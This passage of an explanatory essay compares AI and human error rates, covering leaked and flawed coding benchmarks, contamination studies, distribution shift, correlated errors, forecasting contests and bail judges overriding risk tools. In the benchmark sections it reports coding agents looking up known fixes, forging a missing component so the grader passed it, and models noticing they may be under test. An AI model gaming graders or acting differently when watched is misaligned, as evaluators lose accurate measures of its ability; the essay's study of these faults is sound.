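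The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that models often failed. But it amounts to 82 faulty tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, had estimated on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. The page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI also tested for leaks by using one model to prompt three others for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced details of some tasks that should not have been available to them. Given a fragment of one description, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced the exact human fix. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced its fix, down to the line numbers. The prompting model had access to the answers and could have revealed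 them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for that. OpenAI published no count of leaked tasks, so there is no figure to put into the formula above.

Tests that reject correct work make the error rate too high, and leaks make it too low. The two faults don't simply cancel out, because a model that has memorized the original fix can also reproduce the function name that an unfair test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

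This can reverse the ranking of two models, as an invented example shows. Suppose 82 of the 500 tasks are impossible without inside knowledge. Model A solves 85% of the 418 fair tasks and passes 31 of the unfair ones using memorized fixes, for a total of 386 tasks, or 77%. Model B solves 90% of the fair tasks and none of the unfair ones, for a total of 376, or 75%. B ranks lower despite solving more of the fair tasks, and both published error rates are too high (23% for A, against 15% on the fair tasks, and 25% for B, against 10%).

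### What happened to the successor

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review found 200 broken tasks and a team of engineers found 249, so roughly 30% of the benchmark was unsound. Some tests were again too strict, and others were so lenient that they would pass an incomplete fix. The engineers considered leniency the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The data company Datacurve had also audited the benchmark's automatic grading, and VentureBeat reports that about a third of the verdicts it reviewed were wrong.

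Agents had also been looking up the answers. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit at Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved, it had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's stored history. When Cursor blocked both routes, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

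Opus 4.8 had solved about 55% of all the tasks with retrieved fixes, but blocking retrieval lowered its score by only 14 percentage points. It could evidently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without help, so a retrieved answer doesn't prove that the model lacked the skill. But the lookups distorted comparisons between models. On a related benchmark in several programming languages, Opus 4.8 led the older Opus 4.6 by 15 points with open access and by 6 without it, because the older model had gained almost nothing from it.

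The benchmark's makers then repaired it. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review, and that 480 of the 731 tasks were fixed or dropped. They also cut agents off from the internet and graded each of the agents' fixes in a fresh copy of the software. The fresh copy mattered because some agents that couldn't download a component had forged one, and the forgery passed when the grader ran on the same machine. On the 642 remaining tasks, the best system, Claude Opus 5, passed 99.4%.

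That leaves a failure rate of 0.6%, but a pass still doesn't guarantee a correct fix. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports a later check of 100 of the repaired tasks, in which wrong fixes could pass on 23. One wrong fix was a table listing the 16 queries used in the tests. The grader would have accepted a fix like this from Opus 5, though the check doesn't show that Opus 5 submitted one. Dan and colleagues add that blocking internet access doesn't stop a model from using fixes it memorised in training, and the public fixes are all older than the models.

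### Scoring leaked questions as wrong

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence that benchmark questions leak into models' initial training. The researchers tested four public base models, which have had no later tuning, on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out the next questions in the test with the correct answers, none of which had been in the input. One reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer.

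ERNIE-5.5-Flash, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of one set of programming problems, 85% of a set of science questions and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For another of the four models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 9%, none and under 1%. The researchers then recalculated every average with the leaked questions marked wrong:

| Base model | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
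|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The new score gives no credit for the questions that the check flagged, even those the model might have answered correctly without the leak, so it is a lower bound for those questions. In the example of the 80% score, the new score would be 50%, not 71%.

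On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2% when leaked questions are counted as wrong. But only 19.9% of the questions had not leaked, so the model answered about 86% of those correctly, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. Either it is nearly as good at school mathematics as its original score suggested, or it had also learned from many of the remaining questions without reciting them word for word. The published figures don't show which. They do show beyond reasonable doubt that ERNIE learned from the tests, but not that it is the weakest of the four models.

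### Why rankings can survive

Xiao and Cheng (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They compared how 47 public models did on the original questions from four benchmarks and on paraphrases of them. A model should do about equally well on both if it has the skill, but worse on the paraphrases if it has memorised the original wording. The ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.997 between the two lists and no model moving more than three places.

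Xiao and Cheng first tried the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. It flagged between 62% and 86% of the models trained on the original wording, depending on the training, and none of those trained only on legitimate material. One of the deliberately contaminated models fell 17 places on GSM8K when the questions were paraphrased. So the method can detect large differences between models, but among the 47 models, only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark stood out on both of their checks.

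The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Xiao and Cheng reused answers collected in 2024, from models such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, so their result can't rule out a recent increase in leaks. A high correlation over a long list can also hide a large drop in one model's rank, which would matter to a buyer considering that model. If one model among 47 fell 17 places and the others moved up to fill the gap, the correlation would still be 0.98.

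The method also can't detect a leak that helps all the models equally, as Xiao and Cheng acknowledge. The inflation mentioned in their title, from a few points to about twenty, comes from earlier research. Equal inflation does no harm if someone only has to pick the best model, but it can reverse a decision about whether to defer to a model.

Suppose two triage programs have published error rates of 8% and 12%, and a nurse's measured rate is 10%. If 30% of the test cases leaked to both programs and they got all of those right, their error rates on new cases are about 11% and 17%. The nurse's rate is still 10%, because her patients were new to her. The published rates ranked the two programs correctly, but that ranking doesn't show how either compares with the nurse, and the first program is worse than her on new cases.

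### The tested version and the version people use

Even a test that hasn't leaked may measure a different product from the one people use. In October 2026, testers working for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting. McQue (2026) reported for NPR that 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

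Anthropic, the maker of Claude, objected that part of the test had used its interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit replied that it had got similar results on the web interface that voters use. If so, the objection was reasonable but doesn't explain much of Claude's error rate. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers, so the October figure may no longer apply.

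The software around a model can change its score on programming tests. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in two setups. The model solved 50.5% of the tasks through a plain command line and 54.7% through OpenAI's own programming tool, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. The smallest version of the model solved 37.4% and 52.1% in the same two setups. But when Dan and colleagues ran three other models in three setups each, two hardly changed and the third varied by 7.5 points. A buyer therefore needs the error rate of the whole system, including its settings, since changing the settings can also undo calibration.

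Newer models' outputs also often mention that the task may be a test. If the models behave differently in those cases, test results predict their behaviour in use less well. Jain warns that blocking internet access will not fix this problem.

### Private, fresh and live tests

OpenAI's remedy is to pay experts to write new tasks and keep them private. This deals with copied questions, though not with questions based on published sources. It also makes faults harder for outsiders to find, since they discovered many of the faults in SWE-bench Pro by reading its tasks.

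According to Epoch AI, programmers wrote the 113 tasks in Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects involved. Agents work without internet access, and the grader checks the software's behavior rather than its implementation. The leading model solved 70% of the tasks when DeepSWE was released.

New tests soon become familiar to models. Other researchers later changed the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the changed ones, while another model fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changes may have made some tasks harder, so familiarity doesn't necessarily explain the whole drop. Still, developers can tune a model to a benchmark's style without training it on the questions.

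This is why some researchers favour live tests, in which the examiners keep replacing the questions. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, propose protected pools of questions with published procedures and independent oversight. They argue that the market won't supply enough of these pools. A good question has to be about as hard as the best models can manage, so each generation of questions takes rarer expertise to write, while the company that pays for it captures only part of the benefit. They support this with a simple economic model and with data from the labour platform micro1 on more than a thousand credentialed professionals, which they use to document the premium paid for scarce expert judgment. The short lives of both SWE-bench sets are also consistent with their argument.

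Independent examiners can't certify every result in advance, because lookups depend on what each agent does in each run. Angulo and colleagues therefore want each published score to come with a record of the setup, the controls against leaks and what remains unknown. They had outside reviewers check 41 documents that reported test results, and none of the documents addressed every route by which answers can reach a model.

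A hospital has a simpler option. It can test the model on its own new patients, whose records did not exist when the developer trained it. The staff must still cut off each file at the moment when the nurse would have had to decide. If the file includes a later note from intensive care, the model can look up the answer, as the programming agents did.

### Examinations for people

Human examinations have the same weakness. OpenAI compares a leaked benchmark to giving students the questions and answers before a test, and Song and colleagues compare pursuing benchmark scores to schooling aimed at passing exams. Examiners have worked on the problem much longer than AI researchers. Xiao and Cheng borrowed their approach from research on human tests, which looks for questions that one group finds easier than another group of equal ability.

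Leaks to people are usually smaller than leaks to models. A student who gets a leaked exam paper sees only the questions on it, while a model can be trained on thousands of questions from dozens of tests. A leaked paper also helps only the candidates who saw it, but every copy of a model shares what it learned in training.

The larger difference is in how people use the results. A hospital that hires a nurse who scored 80% on a licensing exam treats the score as a minimum qualification and has experienced staff watch her work for the first months. It doesn't conclude that she will misjudge one patient in five. For the UK scheme that tests mammogram readers, researchers also compared readers' test scores with their results on real patients. Nobody has published such a comparison for most language model benchmarks.

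## How people and machines fail when conditions change

A direct way to compare the nurse with the triage program would be to give both of them unfamiliar cases and count the mistakes. A researcher can at least define "unfamiliar" for the program, by measuring how far the new patients differ from the files it was trained on. But the nurse learned from lectures, thousands of patients and everything she has seen outside work, and nobody recorded any of it. A case that is new to the program may be familiar to her, or the reverse.

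### Unfamiliarity measured by its effect on people

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, get round this by working backwards from people's mistakes. They treat a set of images as unfamiliar to people to the extent that it lowers people's accuracy. Their data come from laboratory experiments in which people sorted pictures into 16 categories of object. The experimenters had distorted many of the pictures, for example by blurring them, lowering the contrast or adding noise, usually at several strengths. Each combination of distortion and strength gets a score:

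score = (average log-odds of a correct answer on the distorted pictures − the same average on clear pictures) / standard deviation on clear pictures

On clear pictures, people's log-odds of answering correctly averaged 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowers accuracy to 80% (log-odds of 1.39) scores (1.39 − 2.14)/0.28, or about −2.7. One that lowers it to 50% scores −7.6, and one that leaves people guessing among the 16 categories scores about −17. This puts blur and low contrast on the same scale, so researchers can compare programs with people on distortions that people find equally hard.

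Accuracy differed significantly from accuracy on clear pictures in 58 of the 65 combinations. The exceptions included slight blurring and a quarter turn of the picture. But only four people saw each combination, and a modest drop is easy to miss with so few people, so a quarter turn may be harder than these results suggest.

The definition is also biased, because it uses people to measure the size of a change. If a new scanner changed the brightness of its images too slightly for any radiologist to notice, the change would score close to zero, even if it doubled a program's errors.

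### Distorted pictures

Xu and colleagues compared the people with 31 programs. All were fairly old by current standards, although some had learned from pictures with captions, as newer models do. The programs were usually more accurate than the people on clear pictures, but often less accurate on strongly blurred ones. Lowering the contrast or removing everything except fine detail did not produce a similar reversal.

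People's accuracy also varied less from one kind of distortion to another. It fell gradually under all of them, while a program might handle one kind very well and fail badly on another. A single figure for how well a program withstands distortion therefore depends heavily on which distortions the tester chose.

To see whether two judges fail on the same pictures, the researchers used a measure called error consistency:

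error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two judges "agree" on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each gets 20 of 100 pictures wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 4 pictures and both right on about 64, an expected agreement of 68%. If both are actually wrong on 12, both are right on 72, so they agree on 84%. Their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Error consistency is 0 when mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

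People made errors more like other people's than almost any program did. Under mild distortion, the same pictures tended to fool several people, who often gave the same wrong answer. Under strong distortion, their mistakes varied more from person to person. The programs trained on captions came closest to the human pattern, but none agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other. Some older networks had an error consistency with people of nearly zero under strong blur or noise.

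Four people make only six pairs per combination, and each person is in three of them. The general pattern is still credible because it recurred across many distortions, but the exact ranking of programs is less reliable.

Xu and colleagues argue that human-like errors make a program more predictable and its failures easier to accept. But there is also a case for preferring errors unlike a human's. If a program is wrong about the same patients as the nurse who checks its work, she will rarely catch its mistakes. Errors she wouldn't make herself are harder to anticipate but easier to correct, at least when she has time to look.

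### New photographs of familiar things

Results on blurred pictures may not carry over to natural changes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 programs under 213 conditions. They found that how well a program handled artificial distortions was at best a weak guide to how well it handled natural changes, meaning new sets of unmodified photographs with different scenes, lighting and objects.

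One of those sets was another team's attempt to re-create the test for ImageNet with new photographs. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. All 78 standard programs were less accurate on the new photographs than on the old ones, but Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which human accuracy was about the same on both sets.

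This is probably the clearest early case of people keeping the same error rate on new material when machines did not. The comparison somewhat favours people, because human reviewers had checked the photographs and kept only those with correct labels, which probably removed most pictures that confused them.

The programs' accuracy on the old test also predicted their accuracy on the new one almost perfectly, so anyone who knew the relationship could have forecast a 79th standard program's accuracy on the new test. But researchers needed labels for the new photographs to find that relationship.

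Taori and colleagues used it to separate two things that buyers easily confuse. In their example, one program falls from 80% to 75% on new photographs and another falls from 90% to 76%. The first has lost less, but the second is still more accurate. They define

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − accuracy expected from the old test

A hospital choosing between the nurse and the program mainly needs to know which will be more accurate after the move. How much accuracy each one loses also matters, because it shows how misleading last year's figures have become.

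Hardly any of the special training methods improved effective robustness on the re-created test. The main exceptions were models trained on far more pictures, and even they gained only about two percentage points. All these models date from 2020 or earlier. Developers have since trained models on much larger and more varied collections, the only method that had worked on several kinds of natural change, so the old losses are a poor estimate for today's models.

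### What current models and people get wrong

Current models do better than people on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether a viewer can work out how a movement changes the layout of a scene. Its questions cover relations, such as which of two objects is closer to a third, and thresholds, such as how many objects lie within a given distance.

| | Relations | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
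| People | 87.2% | 71.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (low effort) | 89.5% | 80.6% |

People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so small gaps in the table mean little. People often answered as if nothing had moved. They were right on 84% of the questions whose answer stayed the same after the movement, but on only 68.5% of those whose answer changed.

This result weakens the broken-leg objection to formulas, which relies on people noticing when a new fact overturns the usual answer. People here often failed to account for a change even though the question was about that change. But a laboratory puzzle about moving objects is very different from work on a hospital ward, where a nurse has much stronger reasons to pay attention.

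Models still have large gaps in visual perception. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides it into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first or tied for first in 14 of them but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max in colour perception. Counting was the weakest area, with accuracy between 4.6% and 27.5% depending on the model.

Even a small change to a question can matter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presents 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs without steam in the foreground of a picture. In another, it must list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, so the researchers could check whether a model that solved one also solved the others.

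The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, with individual results from 80.5% to 92.4%. The share of questions that the weakest of the 18 solved reliably was 80 percentage points lower than the share it could solve given several chances.

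Part of this drop comes from requiring several right answers in a row. A judge who is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, gets four in a row right 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. People would also score lower under this stricter count. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), researchers asked people everyday reasoning questions and later repeated the ones they had got wrong. Their first and second answers were only moderately consistent, so some of the original mistakes were evidently lapses that another attempt might have avoided.

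The selection of questions also works against the models. The first question in each family was included only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. Taori and colleagues found that such filtering can strongly affect results. On photographs chosen because one network had misclassified them, all weaker programs scored close to chance, while stronger ones improved steeply. Nobody filtered the exam for questions that people get wrong, so its error rates can't show whether people or models are more reliable on ordinary questions. They do show that a score from a single try can overstate how often a model will get an easy task right on repeated tries.

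### Forecasting events that have not happened yet

Forecasting tournaments avoid several of these problems. People and programs predict the same events and are scored against the same outcomes. Nobody can leak the answers because they don't exist yet. The questions are new every season, so the tournaments also test both sides on a world that has changed since they last learned about it.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs one such contest. From May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters competed with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs that search for news and then predict by using language models. If an event happens, the bots' score on that question is

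100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means that both teams did equally well. If the bots had given an event that happened a 60% chance and the professionals 66%, the bots would score about −9.5. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). This doesn't prove that the teams are equally good, because the margin of error, calculated roughly from the p-value, is about six points either way.

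| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Anyone who relied on that result a year later would have been badly wrong about the bots. They had probably improved, since their makers keep replacing the models inside them. Events may also have become easier or harder to predict, but that would affect both teams. A measured error rate can therefore go out of date when the judge improves, as well as when the cases change.

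The contest gives the two sides different working conditions. In the spring season, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half. Metaculus also chose the professionals for their excellent records, so the tie doesn't show how the bots compare with an average analyst, who would probably have lost to them.

The teams tied, but Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Combining forecasts may therefore have helped the bots more, perhaps because their mistakes differed more from one another. Adding weaker bots did not help, however. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

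*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026 by the organisers of another contest, reaches a similar conclusion. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how much worse they do on other kinds. One kind is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody will learn what would have followed their victory. This version of the selective labels problem affects the scoring of both people and programs.

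### When every site misses the same case

All these comparisons concern how often a judge is wrong, but when conditions change, it can matter just as much whether many judges are wrong at once.

Suppose a new kind of case turns up once at each of 100 hospitals, and each hospital's doctor has an independent 5% chance of missing it. The expected number of misses is five, and there is only about a 1% chance of more than ten. Now suppose that all the hospitals use the same program instead, and that there is a 5% chance that it can't recognise this kind of case. The expected number of misses is still five, but there is a 95% chance that no hospital misses the case and a 5% chance that all 100 do.

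Most real groups lie somewhere in between. If n judges each have a chance p of missing the case, and r is the correlation between any two judges' misses, then

variance of the number of misses = n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, gives the typical distance from the average. When two judges have the same error rate, r is the same quantity as the error consistency that Xu and colleagues measured. For 100 judges with a 5% chance of missing the case:

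| Correlation r | Expected misses | Standard deviation | Chance that a second opinion also misses a case, before either is given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 2.2 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 7.2 | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 12.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 (identical) | 5 | 21.8 | 5% |

The last column shows the chance that two judges who see the same patient are both wrong. A second opinion from an independent doctor reduces the risk of a miss from 5% to 0.25%, but a second run of an identical program doesn't reduce it. Shared misses are also harder to discover, because a noise audit relies on disagreement between judges.

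A correlation of only 0.1 between doctors' errors more than triples the standard deviation, so many doctors can fail at the same time even when their mistakes are only weakly correlated. The comparison with a program therefore depends on how similar doctors' mistakes are to one another and how similar the program's mistakes are across sites.

A language model's answers vary, so a model used at 100 sites is not quite a single judge. The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* could solve every family of questions given several attempts, so their failures there were lapses. Random lapses will affect different hospitals at different times, much as tired doctors' mistakes do. But repeated answers from one model vary less than answers from different people. In tests for *CogGym* (2026), which compares human and machine cognition, the variation between runs of the same model was 72% of the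 variation between people for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus.

Some failures recur on every run, even across models from different companies. In *HumanSightBench*, the eight models tested before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra all failed on the same 461 of 2,876 items (16%) in all three runs. If their failures had been independent and all items equally hard, each model would have had to fail consistently on about 80% of the items to produce that overlap. Real items differ in difficulty, and a few may have faulty answer keys, so this comparison overstates how much the models resemble one another. Still, a hospital can't assume that a second supplier's program will catch what the first one misses.

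*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified by cause 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models at tasks that require intuition about pictures, such as working out what someone else can see. The most common causes were missing a decisive visual cue and misidentifying a person, object or role. For each task that at least five models failed, the paper calculated the share of failures that had the same cause, and the median share was 80%. There were only eleven categories of cause, so two failures in the same category may have been different mistakes.

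Defenders of machines can reply that doctors with similar training also make similar mistakes. The experiments with distorted pictures support this in general terms, since people tended to fail on the same images, especially when the distortion was mild. *FlowBench* gives some further support, because when two people answered the same question, both were wrong 9% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on roughly 3% to 8% of questions, given people's error rates of 18% on short movements and 28% on long ones. The researchers checked every question that both people missed and found that the answer key was right.

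Neither experiment tested doctors at work, but the mammogram test results from low-income countries suggest that radiologists who have rarely seen a type of small cancer would miss many of the same cases. But individual readers can differ widely on the same mammograms, and a group whose readers differ this much is unlikely to miss every case of a new kind.

The evidence therefore suggests that different people's errors are positively correlated, and that errors by copies of the same program are more strongly correlated, though usually not perfectly. Measuring the difference for a particular task would require testing many doctors and many runs of the program on the same new cases.

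The American program that predicted patients' medical costs as a stand-in for their need had a bias that spread with the software, and the manufacturer found it nationwide. Because every copy predicted the same thing, a single change to what it predicted could in principle help patients everywhere, whereas a hundred doctors with the same bias would each have to learn to correct it.

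## Whether a known error rate makes deference safer

The fourth premise of the argument for deference is that relying on a judge whose error rate has been measured is safer than relying on one whose error rate has not. To test this premise alone, suppose the others are true. A hospital has tested its triage program on a large random sample of this month's patients, and the program misclassifies 12% of them. Nobody has tested the nurse, but the hospital thinks, based on figures for similar nurses elsewhere, that her error rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%.

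### What it costs not to know a rate

A patient comes in, and either the program or the nurse must decide. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, only the chance of a mistake matters. For the nurse it is

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15% = 10%

That is lower than the program's 12%, so the hospital should choose the nurse, even though it knows far less about her. On a single case, the chance of an error is the average of the possible error rates, each weighted by its probability, however far apart those rates are.

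Over 1,000 patients, the program would make about 120 mistakes and the nurse either about 50 or about 150. Her expected total of 100 is still lower. The hospital could still have reason to prefer the program if harm grows faster than the number of mistakes. For instance, if the intensive care unit would be overwhelmed by more than 140 mistakes, the chance of exceeding that number is about 2% with the program and 40% with the nurse.

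Knowing an error rate is more useful when the hospital can act on it. Suppose the hospital scores the nurse's first few hundred decisions and learns which rate is hers. If it keeps her at 5% and switches to the program at 15%, its expected error rate from then on is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 12% = 8.5%, which is lower than if it had chosen either one without testing the nurse. The whole gain comes from measuring her, because the hospital already knew the program's rate. The value of measurement is therefore a reason to test a judge whose error rate is unknown rather than reject her.

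Defenders of the premise can reply that the 10% is a guess, and that people underestimate the error rates of untested colleagues, just as executives underestimated how much expert judgments vary. This is a good reason to raise the guess, preferably using measured rates for comparable people. It is an equally good reason to raise the error rate assumed for a program tested only at another hospital or on a leaked benchmark.

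### A break-even point

Now suppose that some of the hospital's cases are shifted, or unlike those in the program's tests. In this invented example, the program errs in 6% of ordinary cases and 30% of shifted ones. The person errs in 10% and 14%. If s is the share of shifted cases, the overall error rates are

program: 6% + 24% × s

person: 10% + 4% × s

| Share of shifted cases | Program decides all | Person decides all | Program decides ordinary cases, person decides shifted ones |
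|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 7.6% |
| 30% | 13.2% | 11.2% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 18.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |

Deferring to the program leads to fewer errors until shifted cases make up 20% of the total, when the program and the humans each err in 10.8% of cases. Testers who had tried the program on 10,000 ordinary cases would know its 6% error rate on those cases to within half a percentage point, but this would not help them find out whether shifted cases make up more or less than 20% of the hospital's total.

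The break-even share is the program's advantage on ordinary cases divided by the sum of that advantage and the person's advantage on shifted cases. Here it is 4/(4 + 16), or 20%. If the person erred in 26% of shifted cases instead of 14%, perhaps because she had never seen such patients either, it would be 4/(4 + 4), or 50%. A hospital can estimate the program's advantage on ordinary cases from old records. The person's advantage on shifted cases is much harder to know in advance, and when people disagree about whom to trust after a change, they are often disagreeing about how large that advantage is.

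### Recognising the shifted cases

The last column of the table assumes that somebody recognises every shifted case. In practice, the staff or a detector will catch some share h of the shifted cases and wrongly hand over some share f of the ordinary ones. If the error rates within each kind of case stay the same, the overall error rate at the break-even point is

10.8% − 3.2% × (h − f)

Perfect recognition gives 7.6%. A detector that catches 60% of shifted cases and wrongly flags 15% of ordinary ones gives about 9.4%. One that flags cases at random gives 10.8%, because h and f are then equal.

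False alarms matter more when shifted cases are rare. If shifted cases make up only 5% of the total, the same detector raises the error rate slightly, from 7.2% to 7.3%, because it takes many ordinary cases away from the program, which handles them better.

Some shifted cases are easy to recognise because the change shows in the file, as with a new scanner's model number or an empty field where a blood test is missing. A hospital can make it a rule to send every such file to a person. A change that does not appear in the file is harder to recognise. Staff could flag cases where the program's confidence falls below a threshold, but programs often become overconfident after a shift. If the program's confidence is as high on shifted cases as on ordinary ones, h − f will be close to zero wherever staff set the threshold.

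The alternative is to let people decide when to overrule the program. Kahneman wanted machines to make the final decision, and Relihan quotes him as warning that "if you allow people to override algorithms you lose validity". He accepted exceptions such as when a bank employee learns that an applicant approved by the machine has been arrested for fraud.

### Overrides in bail courts

The best field evidence on his claim comes from American judges who see a risk tool's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, develops a method for evaluating judges' overrides of the tool despite the selective labels problem. When they overrode the tool, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most were no more accurate than chance. The other 10% did better than the tool in both accuracy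 and fairness.

The NBER summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports that judges overrode the tool for 12% of the low-risk defendants it recommended releasing and 54% of the high-risk defendants it recommended detaining. The judges had information the tool did not use, including details of the current charges and problems such as mental illness.

The gap between 12% and 54% suggests that many judges wanted to jail fewer people than the tool recommended. A judge who thinks wrongful detention is worse than a missed court date isn't making an error by releasing more people. But a difference in values can't explain why most judges did no better than chance at choosing which recommendations to override, and that finding supports Kahneman.

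*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that the weaker judges were significantly more likely than the stronger ones to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. Adding the extra information to a statistical model improved its predictions of the stronger judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the weaker judges' decisions. That fits the idea that the stronger judges used the information consistently. However, the sample had only 62 judges, so 10% is about six people.

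Kahneman's rule would discard what those six contribute. A court could instead score each judge's overrides and give more discretion to judges with a good record. Like Kahneman's rule, this policy depends on measuring people's performance, and the court would need enough cases per judge to tell skill from luck.

Studies of advice are less favourable to tools than the override study. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares a judge's decisions with and without recommendations from the PSA, a widely used risk tool. The recommendations did not significantly change the overall error rate or the rate of either type of error, and the estimates were fairly precise. The judge's overrides of the tool were not necessarily correct. *Man and machine* covers laboratory studies in which people with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it but less accurately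 than the algorithm alone.

These studies also don't cover the period just after conditions change, when overrides are more likely to help. A court that forbade overrides based on this evidence would be assuming that the tool's advantage holds under the new conditions.

### A judge with advice is a different judge

Organisations often describe the person as a safeguard who checks the machine. They can't estimate how well a nurse checks a program by combining the program's error rate with her error rate when she works alone, because seeing the program's answer changes her own answer.

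In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studies bail judges who received explicit recommendations in some cases and not in others, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. One explanation that fits the results is that a judge faces less blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime if the algorithm recommended leniency.

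Elections can also affect how much judges defer. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. The rate of misconduct before trial hardly changed, so the extra deference brought little visible gain in safety.

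Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, use such problems to criticize what they call the "Better Together Argument", the hope that people will decide better with machines than alone. In one experiment they cite, participants read warnings that Wisconsin's supreme court had required for judges about the limitations of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The warnings had no significant effect on participants' decisions. Solove and Matsumi also quote Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who wrote in 2023 that a hybrid system can "all too easily foster the worst of both worlds", in which the person slows the machine down and makes its answers less consistent through bias, while the machine's speed and rigidity make it harder for the person to weigh the context.

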